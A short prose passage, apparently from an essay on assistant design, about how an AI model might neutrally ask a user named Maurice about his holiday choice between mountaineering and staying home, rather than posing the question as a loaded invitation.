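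How the assistant asks also matters. "Would you like to go mountaineering, or stay at home?" is an invitation, and Maurice may feel like a coward if he turns it down. Instead, it could ask him in private why he went mountaineering last year, without suggesting an answer. If he says he went only because his friends asked him, the assistant can book the week at home before they ask again.
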